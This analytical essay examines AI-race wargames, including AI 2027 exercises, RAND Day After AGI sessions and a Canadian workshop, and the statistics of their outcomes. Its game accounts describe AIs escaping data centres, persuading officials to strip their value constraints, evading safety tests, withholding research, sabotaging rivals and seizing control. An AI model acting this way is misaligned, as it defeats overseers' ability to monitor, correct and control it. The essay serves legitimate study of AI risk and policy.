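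The project had run about 100 games by July 2026, according to its founder and director, Daniel Kokotajlo. That is more than twice the 43 in the Intelligence Rising record. He gave the figure in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and makes a podcast. He described the endings from memory and gave rough numbers for only a few of them.

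### How an exercise runs

Most of the games begin within the story of *AI 2027*, a narrative forecast that the project published in April 2025. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates AI research, which leads to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. In one ending, the United States and China race on until AI systems that nobody controls take over. In the other, OpenBrain gives up a few months of its lead to make its AI trustworthy and then resumes the race. The project drew on about 25 early exercises to write the story.

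Around a dozen people take part in each exercise. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the usual roles are the Chinese Communist Party, the American president, the heads of OpenBrain and a rival company, the NATO allies, the general public and the AIs. The roles vary from game to game. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, has written about playing the AI in a game whose other roles included a president, a chief of staff and the entire AI safety community, which was played by one man.

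A round takes about 30 minutes and represents a few months. Each player says what their actor does, and a facilitator from the project guides the story. A typical session has six or seven rounds and covers about a year.

AI improves at the pace of the scenario unless the players slow it down, rather than through dice rolls as in Intelligence Rising. The standard game opens a few months before AI systems can do AI research without people, although some versions move that moment from 2027 to 2028, 2029 or 2030. The endings are therefore evidence about what people might do once very rapid progress is close, but not about whether it will come.

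The organisers ask players to do what they think their actor would realistically do. The games have no points or formal victory conditions, so someone has to judge who won from the final state of the world.

The AI's goals come either from its player or from chance. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from the ones its developers meant it to have. In the games that fed into *AI 2027*, the person playing the AIs could decide whether they were misaligned. Adler rolled dice instead, and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival before the good of humanity if it had to choose. Other games have drawn the goals at random from a set that includes aligned, misaligned and mixed ones. The other players have to work out what the AI's goals are.

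### How the standard games usually end

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the standard games usually turn out much like *AI 2027*. The United States races China, American companies race one another, and the president and the companies struggle over who controls the AI. Other countries realise only gradually that they are about to lose their power. The public is very angry but usually achieves little. By the last turn, superintelligent AIs exist. The human players, each hoping to beat the others, have encouraged the AIs to improve themselves and put them in charge of more and more things. Kokotajlo said that misaligned AIs "could easily take over" at that point.

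Kokotajlo's "usually" refers to how often humans end up vulnerable to the AIs, not how often the AIs win. What happens next depends on the AIs' goals. In some games the AIs' player had made them aligned, so humanity survived and the struggle shifted to which people would command them. In others the AIs were misaligned, and those games often ended in AI takeover.

The frequency of AI takeovers also depends on the odds the organisers set for the AIs having misaligned goals. Suppose, for illustration, that the AIs could take over in 80 games out of 100, and do so whenever they are misaligned. If the dice give them misaligned goals half the time, about 40 games end in takeover. If the dice do so three-quarters of the time, about 60 games end that way, even though the human players behave no differently. Adler explains that the dice reflect a view he shares with the project's team, that nobody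 yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. Because the game builds in this uncertainty, its results cannot reduce it.

Kokotajlo said much less about dominance by people. He mentioned "concentration of power issues" in games with aligned AIs, but did not say how often a president or a company ended up able to impose its will on everyone else. His account therefore supports a claim about how vulnerable humans become to AI, but not one about how often a single human actor wins.

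The games' resemblance to *AI 2027* is weak evidence for that forecast. Kokotajlo said the resemblance was no coincidence, because some of the games were part of the research for the story. Most later games start from the story or a modified version of it, so players begin with its race already under way.

### Deals that come too late

Players in these games want a deal more often than they get one. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said that players strongly wanted some kind of agreement in probably a majority of the games behind *AI 2027*. American and Chinese leaders worried about misalignment, unemployment, and losing a war if the other side automated its weapons first. But each side feared that the other would sign and then run self-improving AI in a secret data centre. Kokotajlo concluded that governments need ways to check where AI chips are and what they are being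 used for, so that an agreement doesn't have to rest on trust.

By July 2026 he had seen the United States and China agree to an emergency shutdown in many games, though not most. They often agreed only after a specific shock, such as an AI escaping from its data centre, and by then it was usually too late. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a game whose turns cover two years each, also saw talks begin too late, so the short turns of the AI Futures exercise can't be the whole explanation for the delay.

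Three or four games stopped while the outcome was still unclear. An AI had escaped and was moving between collections of laptops to avoid the police. In response, governments had shut down the vast majority of the world's data centres and formed an international consortium to rebuild AI slowly and openly. Meanwhile, the United States, China or both were secretly continuing to develop AI on a small number of smuggled chips.

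Then time ran out. The rogue AI was the smartest mind on the planet, but it had very little computing power for research and needed human allies to hide it. The consortium had most of the world's computing power but was frightened, cautious and hard to coordinate. Kokotajlo thought the result was open, though he would not bet heavily against the AI. These games are unresolved, and they cannot be counted as ending in agreement because of the secret projects.

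### The view from the AI's chair

Adler points out that the plans he made while playing a superintelligence were probably worse than any a real one would devise. Having a person play the AI should therefore make it too weak in these games, and an AI that loses to the human players might have won with better plans.

Adjudication can also have the opposite effect and make takeovers too common, if the facilitator lets the AI persuade people too easily. In one game, the AI gained effective control through persuasion before it was superhuman at persuading. Once AIs were capable enough, everyone who mattered strategically needed an AI adviser, and the AIs used any conflict between humans to advance their own goals. Humans under the AI's influence could also rewrite the document that set its values, removing the restraints that had kept it obedient. It is uncertain whether this would work on real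 presidents, and at least one participant doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive.

The AI in that game sought power within ethical limits. The American companies failed to catch it because their safety tests checked mainly for outrageous behaviour, which this AI would have avoided. An AI represented only by a dice roll at the end of a game could not pass a test in this way, since it has no behaviour to examine.

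Some AI players have refused to race. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours about a game in which the AIs of several companies warned anyone who would listen that they probably couldn't align their successors. They recommended a pause, but the chief executives told them to go faster. He also recalled misaligned AIs that deliberately slowed their own research because they couldn't work out how to make the next generation safe for themselves, let alone for people. In another game, an American AI refused to improve AI capabilities until people it trusted ran the companies, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime.

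An AI that holds back could prolong a balance of power or give humans time to negotiate a treaty. But it faces the same pressure as its makers, because another company's AI may go ahead anyway. The American AI that made demands also began with unusually favourable goals, so its restraint may have come largely from the game's set-up.

### A worried Washington and a worried Beijing

About ten of the 100 games started from a different point, based on *AI 2040: Plan A*, the project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Under the deal, the two countries would prevent AI research from accelerating out of control, publish how they train their most advanced systems, and let other companies and countries catch up. Superintelligence would arrive around 2040. These games begin after the two governments have informally agreed to a deal like this, and the players decide whether to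 go through with it and on what terms.

These games have gone much better on average. In one, an unusually worried and competent American government led a pause that held, and the humans won easily. In another, the countries limited the computing power available for AI development but could not see what developers did with it. The limits were so tight that alignment research made little progress in several years. A new administration then lifted the restrictions and the race resumed. Something went wrong on the way to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened about twice.

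He also recalled a game in which researchers had solved alignment, but the American president made himself dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Europe and others tried to stop them, apparently without much success. Neither man could impose his will on the other, so this was not a single-actor ending, even if each had complete control at home. If both kept the deal, it was an agreement ending. That category describes how a contest is settled, so it includes settlements that most people would regard as a disaster.

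The AIs won easily this time in a variant called "Optimal China", which reversed the roles by making the Chinese government the worried and competent player. The government regarded both human extinction and American dominance in AI as unacceptable, while the other players acted much as people expect their real counterparts to act.

Bargaining leverage helps to explain the difference. A government's leverage depends on its fallback, meaning what it can expect if the talks fail. The United States had more computing power and international influence, so its fallback was to win the race and accept some risk of AI takeover. In a hypothetical race, the United States has a 90% chance of winning if humans stay in control, the winner takes everything, and a deal would remove the risk of takeover. If the United States puts the risk of takeover at 10%, it expects 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% of the future, from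 racing. If it puts the risk at 50%, it expects 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Each side accepts any deal that gives it more than its fallback, so a more worried United States would accept a smaller share.

| Worried government | American fallback | Chinese fallback | American shares both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 45% | 9% | 45% to 91% |
| China | 81% | 5% | 81% to 95% |

If the United States is worried, the two countries can share the future equally and both gain. If only China is worried, the United States will insist on at least 81% of it. A frightened China might accept that, but China in this game also refused to live under American dominance, so no deal was possible with an unworried United States.

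The game itself went much the same way. China could make its own AI safer and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, but it had nothing to offer an American government that did not fear takeover. American influence had also mattered in the Plan A game, where even economic partners such as Brazil would not support China's counterproposal because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

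The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of who is worried. The Plan A game began with an informal agreement between the two governments, which gave its players a head start on a treaty. The comparison is also between single games, whose players and AI goals could differ. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly by pressing for a deal early, and he wanted to try the scenario again. But play began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to gain leverage.

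Leverage can also change during a game. In "Optimal China", non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan's chip factories more important, because a month of their output was now larger relative to the computing power that remained. A country with less computing power than its rivals could gain from such an exchange if it controlled the supply of new chips.

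### Kokotajlo's forecast for Plan A

The 100 games covered in the July 2026 interview were real games of every kind, and only about ten of them began with Plan A. These results appear under the heading "Playing out the Plan A scenario 100 times", which is easy to misread.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, which he compared to playing Russian roulette with everyone. The project separately estimates a 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A will happen at all. Both figures are judgements about the real world rather than shares of games that ended a certain way.

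The forecast is close to the takeover rate in the games, roughly two in about ten, or 20%, but the match is weak evidence because there were so few games. Even if exactly two out of ten games had ended in takeover, and each game were an independent trial under the same conditions, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 56%.

The forecast also assumes a different main cause of failure. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely way for Plan A to fail is that regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake, probably early on. His second concern is that the deal breaks down and countries start racing again. The game he described in most detail is closer to this second failure, because a new government lifted the restrictions after several years. A person can reasonably learn from games and still make a forecast that differs from their frequencies, but the 15% shouldn't then be presented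 as the games' result.

### One AI faction or millions

A win for the AIs is not always clearly a win for a single actor. After the "Optimal China" game, a critic objected that the design had too few AIs with separate goals. Companies run many copies of the same model, and each copy may receive different instructions. The critic expects most of an AI's goals to come from those instructions and the software around the model, while its training mainly sets limits. On this view, thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs would have different goals, even if they all came from one model.

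The organisers thought it reasonable, as a first approximation, to model the world as one to four AI factions and a crowd of minor ones. They argued that the AIs in OpenAI's data centres would all work under essentially the same standing instructions, with a few variants designed to cooperate. In the game, those AIs made up 20% of the world's AI population at first and a little over 50% at one point. The five largest factions controlled about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. Millions of smaller AIs could cause trouble or raise the alarm, but they had little power.

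The answer is convincing about how many groups of AIs could matter, but less so about whether the members of each group want the same thing. If one company owns half the world's computers, its AIs share an employer, but they might still disagree about whether to overthrow it. Some evidence from the game supports the critic. AIs with different standing instructions often came into conflict, and during a power struggle inside an American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and wrote the instructions.

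The design also affects how easily AIs can unite. When one person plays all the AIs, the AIs can coordinate without having to find or trust one another. The player can act out disagreements, and did so here, but no game can track millions of separate goals. In one phase of "Optimal China", the public could not use the strongest model, so a single AI with nearly half the world's computing power was far ahead of the others. In another phase, the public had access to the most advanced AIs. That access did not change the outcome, though it might have if there had been a pause.

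A record of only "the AIs won" is not enough to classify a game, because it could describe either an AI takeover or a balance among rival AI factions.

The AI Futures Project's written scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores closer competition. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain dominates the American race, but here two strong competitors are only a month behind it. The closer race reflects the industry at the start of 2026, when several companies were competing for the lead. The scenario is not a game, so it does not add to the total number of runs, but it gives a reason to doubt endings that depend on one company being far ahead from the start.

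The AI Futures Project's *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* proposes an online version of the exercise in which language models could play the other characters, with the goal of eventually attracting millions of people. If the software recorded how every session ended, it could produce the tally of outcomes that Kokotajlo's recollections can't provide.

### The Endgame and the animals wargame

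D. Scott Phoenix's The Endgame also includes an AI faction, but it is shorter and looser. About 40 people tested it in Berkeley, California, in a session of about an hour and a half, compared with six hours or more for an AI Futures exercise. They played AI companies, the American and Chinese governments, investors, the public and the AI. In each of three rounds, they announced their actions and a game master decided the results. Players had no fixed budget of money, chips or staff, so the game master largely determined how much they could do in a turn.

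The United States and China went to war early. The three people who played the public complained for two rounds and then attempted some kind of coup against the American government. The conflict was unresolved when the game ended. Some players were unsure whether the AI faction was a superintelligence with aims of its own or a group of people misusing powerful models. Even a clear victory for the faction would therefore be hard to classify, because only a victory by a superintelligence would be an AI takeover.

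Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the *AI 2027* exercise. Its *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a game in Warsaw in September 2025 with 19 leaders of the animal movement. They played governments, AI companies, meat producers, campaigners, funders and the media in four rounds over three hours. The scenario began in January 2029, with China promoting an AI-managed system for raising caged chickens at home and in Africa.

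After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had developed AGI. No player's choices had caused this, but it immediately changed what players could do. Vegan employees at a large AI company had gone on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, and the strike had briefly worked. Once AGI could replace the strikers, the American government ordered the company to dismiss them.

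The race between the United States and China soon dominated the game. The Americans tightened controls on chip exports, China made a deal with the European Union for chip components, and an agreement to pause AI soon collapsed. By the final turn China was stockpiling food and the two sides seemed close to a world war, but play stopped before any war had been decided. Sentient Futures reported that every run had moved towards conflict between the two powers. The organisers offered the results as a starting point for thinking about strategy, not as a prediction, and said that next time they might require more of the players' actions to concern animals instead of the AI race.

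## RAND and government exercises that stop before an ending

The players in Berkeley and Warsaw ran out of time before anyone had won. The exercises that RAND and several governments hold stop early on purpose, once the players have given their advice, so they can't be included in a count of endings. But they show what informed people recommend when they face a race or a rogue AI, and estimating how often one actor ends up dominant requires that information too.

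### One session, from briefing to recommendation

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI runs the largest series, the Day After AGI exercises. Girven counted 52 runs by October 2025, which used nine scenarios and took more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasted two hours and had about 13 players. The 52 runs total about 104 hours of play, roughly half the time that the Intelligence Rising facilitators spent on 43 games. RAND has since said that it has run hundreds of simulations, but has not given an exact count.

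This exercise format is much older than its use for AI races. RAND used it to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to information warfare in 1995. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six runs in the first half of that year, about a conflict in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia. The organisers revised the exercise as they went and used each run to refine their ideas.

The AGI series has a similar purpose, which Girven sums up as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of AGI could be so large, and are so hard to foresee, that American policy will probably develop through crises rather than ahead of them. They therefore want to learn which questions officials would need answered in a crisis, which capabilities officials would wish they had, and which plans to write beforehand.

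A session needs 10 to 16 players, who do not have to prepare. In the runs that Smith and colleagues describe, the players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level members of the National Security Council who advise the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Players represent the interests of their departments but need not imitate anyone who has held the post. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

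First, an expert briefs the committee on the crisis, using intelligence reports and public information, and answers questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the United States should try to achieve. The players consider options drawn up by their fictional staffs and recommend one or more to the president. In the second turn, the crisis usually gets worse. The committee hears another briefing and gives new advice, and the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first response. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to look for earlier steps that could have prevented it.

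No one adjudicates between the two turns. The organisers wrote the second briefing in advance, so a committee that wanted to confront China would hear essentially the same one as a committee that wanted to talk to it. All the players are also on the same side. No team plays China, an AI company or the AI, so nobody can accept an offer, retaliate or pull ahead. The game would still need a decision by the president, a reaction from each rival and a ruling on what happened to reach an ending.

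A notetaker records each session by writing down the issues, capabilities and plans that players raise or imply. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from several runs. This is a sensible way to find out what a government lacks, but it does not require anyone to record whether or how each committee finally voted.

Smith and colleagues intend to look for trends once enough groups have played the same scenario. They also plan variants, such as one in which the government can quickly trace the source of an attack. Comparing such a variant with the original would make the series an alternative conditions game in Bartels's sense. The runs so far don't qualify because the organisers slightly changed the scenario and the courses of action as they gained experience.

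### What the scenarios are about

Four of RAND's reports cover 46 runs between them, and only six of those runs concern a race to AGI:

| Scenario | Runs | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Two economic scenarios | 26 | AI disrupts the economy and society |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-designed virus causes a pandemic |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China and an American company approach AGI |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | AI agents that nobody controls attack infrastructure |

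Girven also promised a report on another scenario, Cyber Surprise.

The race in Viral Uplift is for weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants, who learned that someone had accidentally released the virus and that several states and other groups were trying to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, and when to threaten retaliation. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. A state could follow that advice whether or not it was trying to win a race to AGI, so these runs provide little evidence about whether one actor would end up dominant.

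### Two Moonshots: racing or an entente

Both turns of Two Moonshots rest on claims that outsiders could not easily check. In the first, the Chinese leadership expects to reach AGI within twelve months, and in the second, an American company announces that it has already done so. In all six runs, the committee had to decide how much to believe these claims before deciding what to do. Predd and colleagues found that the advice also depended on how each player defined AGI, because the definition affected how much time the government seemed to have.

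Much of the players' practical advice favoured racing. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to remove constraints on American companies. They also saw opportunities to give the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. These measures would all speed up the race without directly harming China's programme.

Beyond that, the players disagreed. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. The report's key takeaways do not distinguish between ways of countering China's progress, which could range from export controls to sabotage. Players who expected the first AGI to bring a lasting advantage were more interested in measures that might help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous. They also wanted to act faster than the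 government's usual procedures allow.

Players who put more weight on safety recommended steps towards an entente with China, meaning an understanding between rivals that falls short of an alliance. They accepted that the United States might have to give up some of its advantage to get one. This fits the bargaining in the AI Futures games, where a government that fears AI takeover will settle for a smaller share of the future. Allies do not appear in the key takeaways, although an American effort to slow China down would probably need their help with chips.

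The division seems to come from two beliefs, that the first AGI brings lasting power and that AGI is dangerous whoever builds it. A player can hold both, and so have a reason to race and a reason to make a deal. Fear of AI alone therefore doesn't predict a player's advice. The advice also depends on whether the player thinks China would keep an agreement, and on how much would be lost if China broke it.

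The key takeaways explain the division but give no numbers for it. Even exact numbers would only describe responses to one sequence of events. The committee first hears that China has started a crash programme, which invites a competitive response. It might have been more willing to talk if it had heard first about the American company's breakthrough and then about Beijing's worry.

The second turn is also relevant to whether a state and its companies form one bloc. The company wants help from Washington, but the players had no established way of dealing with the company. They wanted a framework for cooperation between the government and AI developers, and a government able to judge technical claims for itself. In Intelligence Rising, the Chinese government and its company usually planned together from the start, while the committees in Two Moonshots treated that kind of cooperation as something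 the United States still had to build.

### China as a partner against a rogue AI

Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and similar attacks are under way around the world. The committee does not know who is responsible. A week later in the story, it learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. They have spread through the world's networks and are taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

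In the first turn, whether players wanted to confront China or cooperate with it depended on who had launched the attack. If China had, players regarded it as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt further moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had, players wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so blaming China for an AI accident could start a war between the two states best placed to contain the accident.

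Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Such steps allow more time to decide, which is valuable when the alternatives are hard to reverse.

Once they knew that an AI was the attacker, participants in all four runs called international cooperation vital, including with China. They wanted the US and Chinese governments to set up a back channel on rogue AI before any crisis, so that officials would already know whom to call. But they also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting American weakness during the attack.

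In Two Moonshots, where China was the competitor, players disagreed about whether to seek an understanding with it. In Robot Insurgency, where an AI was the attacker, some players in every run wanted China's help. The contrast is suggestive, but the scenarios differed in many other ways and had different players. The agreement in Robot Insurgency also came after the briefing had removed all doubt about the cause of the attack, and real governments might never have that certainty.

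Cooperation might also have come too late. Many players thought an effective response could be nearly impossible once the AI had spread so widely. Kokotajlo saw something similar in the AI Futures games, where an escaped AI often prompted a shutdown agreement that no longer helped. In Robot Insurgency, however, the organisers decided how far the AI would spread, so the players' pessimism partly reflects the scenario they were given.

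The four groups were also quite different. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and 11 of them were in the fourth run. Nine of the 12 people in the third run were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues selected officials mainly for their work on AI or national security, then added people whom others recommended. This method produces well-informed discussion, but the participants aren't a representative sample of the people who would make the actual decisions.

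### The Ottawa workshop: endings as starting points

CIGI and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry. The organisers gave participants finished futures set in 2030, rather than having them play towards an ending, and asked what the dangers were and what governments should do about them.

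CIGI built the futures from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves (five possibilities), whether people can control it (two), and whether there are many leading developers, a few or one (three). That gives 30 combinations, from which the organisers chose five:

| Future | Situation in 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI has barely improved, but many more people use it |
| Precarious Precipice | AI is powerful but still short of AGI |
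| Hypercompetition | Two or more actors control superintelligent AIs |
| Hyperpower | One actor controls the only superintelligent AI |
| Rogue ASI | People have lost control of one or more superintelligent AIs |

Hyperpower ends with one dominant actor, and Rogue ASI could too. Those two endings out of five don't show how likely such an outcome is, because the organisers preferred extreme and neglected futures to likely ones. They thought it very unlikely that people could control a superintelligence developed so quickly, but included futures where people do because some companies and policymakers are aiming for them.

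The workshop is more informative about how others might react to dominance. The group that discussed an American superintelligence expected many people to have paid access to it, while the head of one company kept ultimate control and reserved the most dangerous uses. Several participants saw nuclear war as the main risk, because a rival might strike before the gap became too wide. Others feared a struggle inside the United States, from nationalisation of the company to a military coup. The United States might also pretend to destroy its system under an agreement and secretly keep using it.

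These reactions resemble what happens in Intelligence Rising, where the trailing bloc often attacks because it fears what the leader will do. The participants in Ottawa also stressed that believing someone has superintelligence may matter more than whether they actually have it. If so, an apparent lead could provoke a war before anyone is dominant. No one in the Ottawa group played the rival, so the group could not test how a rival would behave.

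Reactions depended heavily on the dominant actor's nationality. The group discussing an American superintelligence debated its possible benefits, while the group discussing a Chinese one identified none, and some members called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Some Canadians considered the United States an ally that shared their values. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, one suggestion was to hope to stay on the United States' good side. In a game, people with these views may accept an American lead but fight a Chinese one.

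Futures with several superintelligences still worried the participants. They compared a rivalry between two state-controlled systems to the Cold War and feared that one side would misjudge the other's strength. CIGI thought a stable balance was possible if neither side could win without serious damage to itself, but expected the period before it to be especially dangerous. If companies controlled the systems, some participants expected market forces to leave one company dominant, or governments to seize control. A multipolar world in 2030 might therefore later become a single-actor one.

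In the closing discussion, one participant said the riskiest futures were those in which the fewest actors held superintelligence. CIGI recorded such concerns and recommendations without votes or ratings. Its summary uses phrases such as "some contributors" and "multiple participants", so a view might have been held by two people or by most of a group.

### Three European cabinets

The European exercises placed players in governments that were not leading the race. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a two-turn Day After crisis.

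Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly supported and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safety limits. Anyone could download and run this open-weight model, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT.

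The exercises showed what officials found hard to decide and what they wished they had prepared. Participants spent time arguing about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because no one had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They could not assess the model independently, so they had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. They wanted emergency plans, reviews of cyber defences, and international arrangements that could take effect quickly, because negotiations were too slow once the crisis had begun.

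This complicates two assumptions common in these games, though it does not show who would win a race. A state that funds a company does not necessarily control it, so treating the two as a single actor may overstate the government's power. A leader's advantage may not last if another developer gives away an equally good model. The officials also had to decide whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. This is a smaller version of the choice about China in Robot Insurgency.

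### Government games without published endings

No government or think tank appears to have run its own AGI exercise to an outcome and published the result. The nearest examples lack either an opponent or AGI. *Red Kraken*, an exercise by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had an opponent but not AGI. Members of two congressional committees played the American government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations played Beijing. The crisis was set in 2027, with the Chinese military surrounding Taiwan and preparing cyberattacks. The two sides were not competing for powerful AI, and winning would not have given either one command over all its rivals.

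Officials may have played other games in private. If so, the published results could be selective, since a government has little reason to announce that its own team lost control of an AI or started a war. The lack of published endings is therefore not evidence that such games usually end without these outcomes.

### From choices to endings

Even when an exercise stops at a recommendation, analysts can measure the share of runs in which players pick a given response at a given point. To estimate the share of runs that would end with one dominant actor, they must multiply the probability of each response by the probability that it leads to that ending, then add up the results.

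Suppose, for illustration, that six committees play a scenario like Two Moonshots, and that four recommend racing and two recommend a deal. Suppose also that racing leads to a single-actor ending 40% of the time and seeking a deal does so 10% of the time. The overall probability is then (4/6 × 40%) + (2/6 × 10%), or 30%. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time:

| Changed assumption | Probability of a single-actor ending |
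|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Committees choose racing 22% of the time | 17% |
| Committees choose racing 96% of the time | 39% |
| Racing leads to dominance 10% of the time | 10% |
| Racing leads to dominance 80% of the time | 57% |

The usual 95% confidence interval for four committees out of six is 22% to 96%, so such a small sample leaves it very uncertain how often committees choose to race. In this example, though, uncertainty about the consequences of racing matters more. Hundreds more sessions could give a precise estimate of how often committees choose to race, but they would not narrow the range for the consequences at all, because no one in those sessions adjudicates the result.

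Counting each player as a separate observation would not solve the problem of small samples. Six committees of 12 contain 72 people, but committee members hear one another's arguments and may follow a persuasive colleague. Their individual views are still worth recording, because the recommendation alone doesn't show whether the vote was seven to five or unanimous, and another committee may be more likely to repeat a unanimous decision.

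The options offered to players also matter. If the fictional staffs offer three ways to speed up American research and one vague proposal for talks, racing will probably look more popular than it would if they had offered a detailed treaty. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warns that small numbers of runs and uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming, even in games that claim to be analytic. Reports of how often players made a choice should therefore include the exact briefing and options they had, and any changes between runs.

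Finally, the committees represent only the American side. If the United States proposed a deal in a third of cases and China accepted half of those proposals, the two sides would sign a deal in only a sixth of cases, and some of those deals might fail. RAND's committees can help estimate how often the United States would propose a deal. Estimating how often China would accept would take comparable sessions in which people who know the Chinese government well play its leaders. Neither kind of session would establish whether officials make the same choices in office as in play.

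## What can be counted from an incomplete record

RAND's exercises stop before an ending, so any count has to come from games played to the end. The facilitators of those games describe the endings mostly in words, and turning their descriptions into numbers gives very wide ranges, even leaving aside whether the games resemble reality. Intelligence Rising is the best source for a count because its record has a fixed total of 43 games and lists who ran each one.

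### The numbers people attach to "often" and "few"

Since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have studied what people mean by words such as "often". *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) combines 20 studies of 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the average differed only modestly between studies, although the questions and contexts varied. "Possible" was an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people. "Always" averaged 98% and "never" 1%.

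Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" roughly halves a word's distance to 0% or 100%. A reader who takes "often" to mean 60% would take "very often" to mean about 80%. When combined with such modifiers, "often" had roughly the same average meanings as "likely" and "probable". Few people would call something likely if it happened less than half the time, so the average reader probably takes "often" to mean more than half the time.

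However, an average is a poor guide to what one writer meant. In *Different or the Same?*, 146 people, mainly students in Chemnitz, Germany, gave a typical, a lowest and a highest value for each of 11 German frequency words. The researchers modelled each word from these answers as a range with a centre, which makes it possible to test whether two words differ enough to be worth distinguishing. The more recent *Developmental trajectories in the understanding of everyday uncertainty terms* also represents vague words as probabilities, and examines when children begin to use them as adults do.

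Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that more than one team "often" developed radically transformative AI on the final turn. If "often" can mean anything from a quarter to three-quarters, that is 11 to 32 of the 43 games. If it means more than half, as the averages suggest, the range is 22 to 32.

A shared finish counts as a several-actor ending only if the teams belong to different blocs and their systems are safe. Suppose, for illustration, that four-fifths of shared finishes involved both blocs, and that each of two systems independently had a 70% chance of being safe. Both would then be safe 49% of the time. If between 25% and 75% of games ended in a shared finish, between 10% (0.25 × 0.8 × 0.49) and 29% (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.49) of games would end with several actors in this way.

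The wording is more useful for counting games that ended in agreement. The facilitators report that players agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly in "few" games, and that at least one party "usually" defected. If "few" means at most 10 games and "usually" means more than half of them, at most 4 games, or 9% of the total, had an agreement that nobody broke. The maximum number of games ending in agreement would be higher if "few" meant as many as 15, or if some parties cheated and then returned to the treaty before play stopped.

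A writer can also make a vague word more precise by adding a few words. Kokotajlo said that shutdown agreements came about in many of the AI Futures games, though not most. "Many" alone could have meant almost any number, but "not most" means no more than half.

### Twenty-six games without a form

Facilitators filled in forms for 17 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, leaving 26 without one. Suppose someone sorted the 17 forms into the five kinds of ending and found 3 single-actor endings, a number invented for this example.

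If none of the other 26 games had a single-actor ending, the share over all 43 would be 3/43, or 7%. If all of them did, it would be 29/43, or 67%. The forms alone are compatible with everything in between. Other invented results give ranges just as wide:

| Single-actor endings in the 17 forms | Lowest possible share of 43 | Highest possible share of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% |
| 3 | 7% | 67% |
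| 10 | 23% | 84% |
| 17 | 40% | 100% |

The gap is always 26/43, or about 60 percentage points. Even whether one actor dominated in most of the games can't be determined, because 17 forms are too few to show the 22 single-actor endings needed to confirm it or the 22 other endings needed to rule it out.

The rate in the forms, 3 in 17 or 18%, can't safely be applied to the games without a form, because the games with forms weren't chosen at random. Facilitators were encouraged, but not required, to complete the forms, and they may have been more willing to write up a dramatic game than a dull one. One facilitator may also have been more diligent than the others, so that his way of running the game is over-represented.

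A middle course is to set a plausible limit on how much the missing games differed from the recorded ones. If their rate of single-actor endings was between half and double the rate in the forms, the share over all 43 games would be between 12% and 28%. This range is much narrower than 7% to 67%, but only because of the assumed limit. Someone who thinks that facilitators mostly skipped the form after one-sided games should not accept that assumption.

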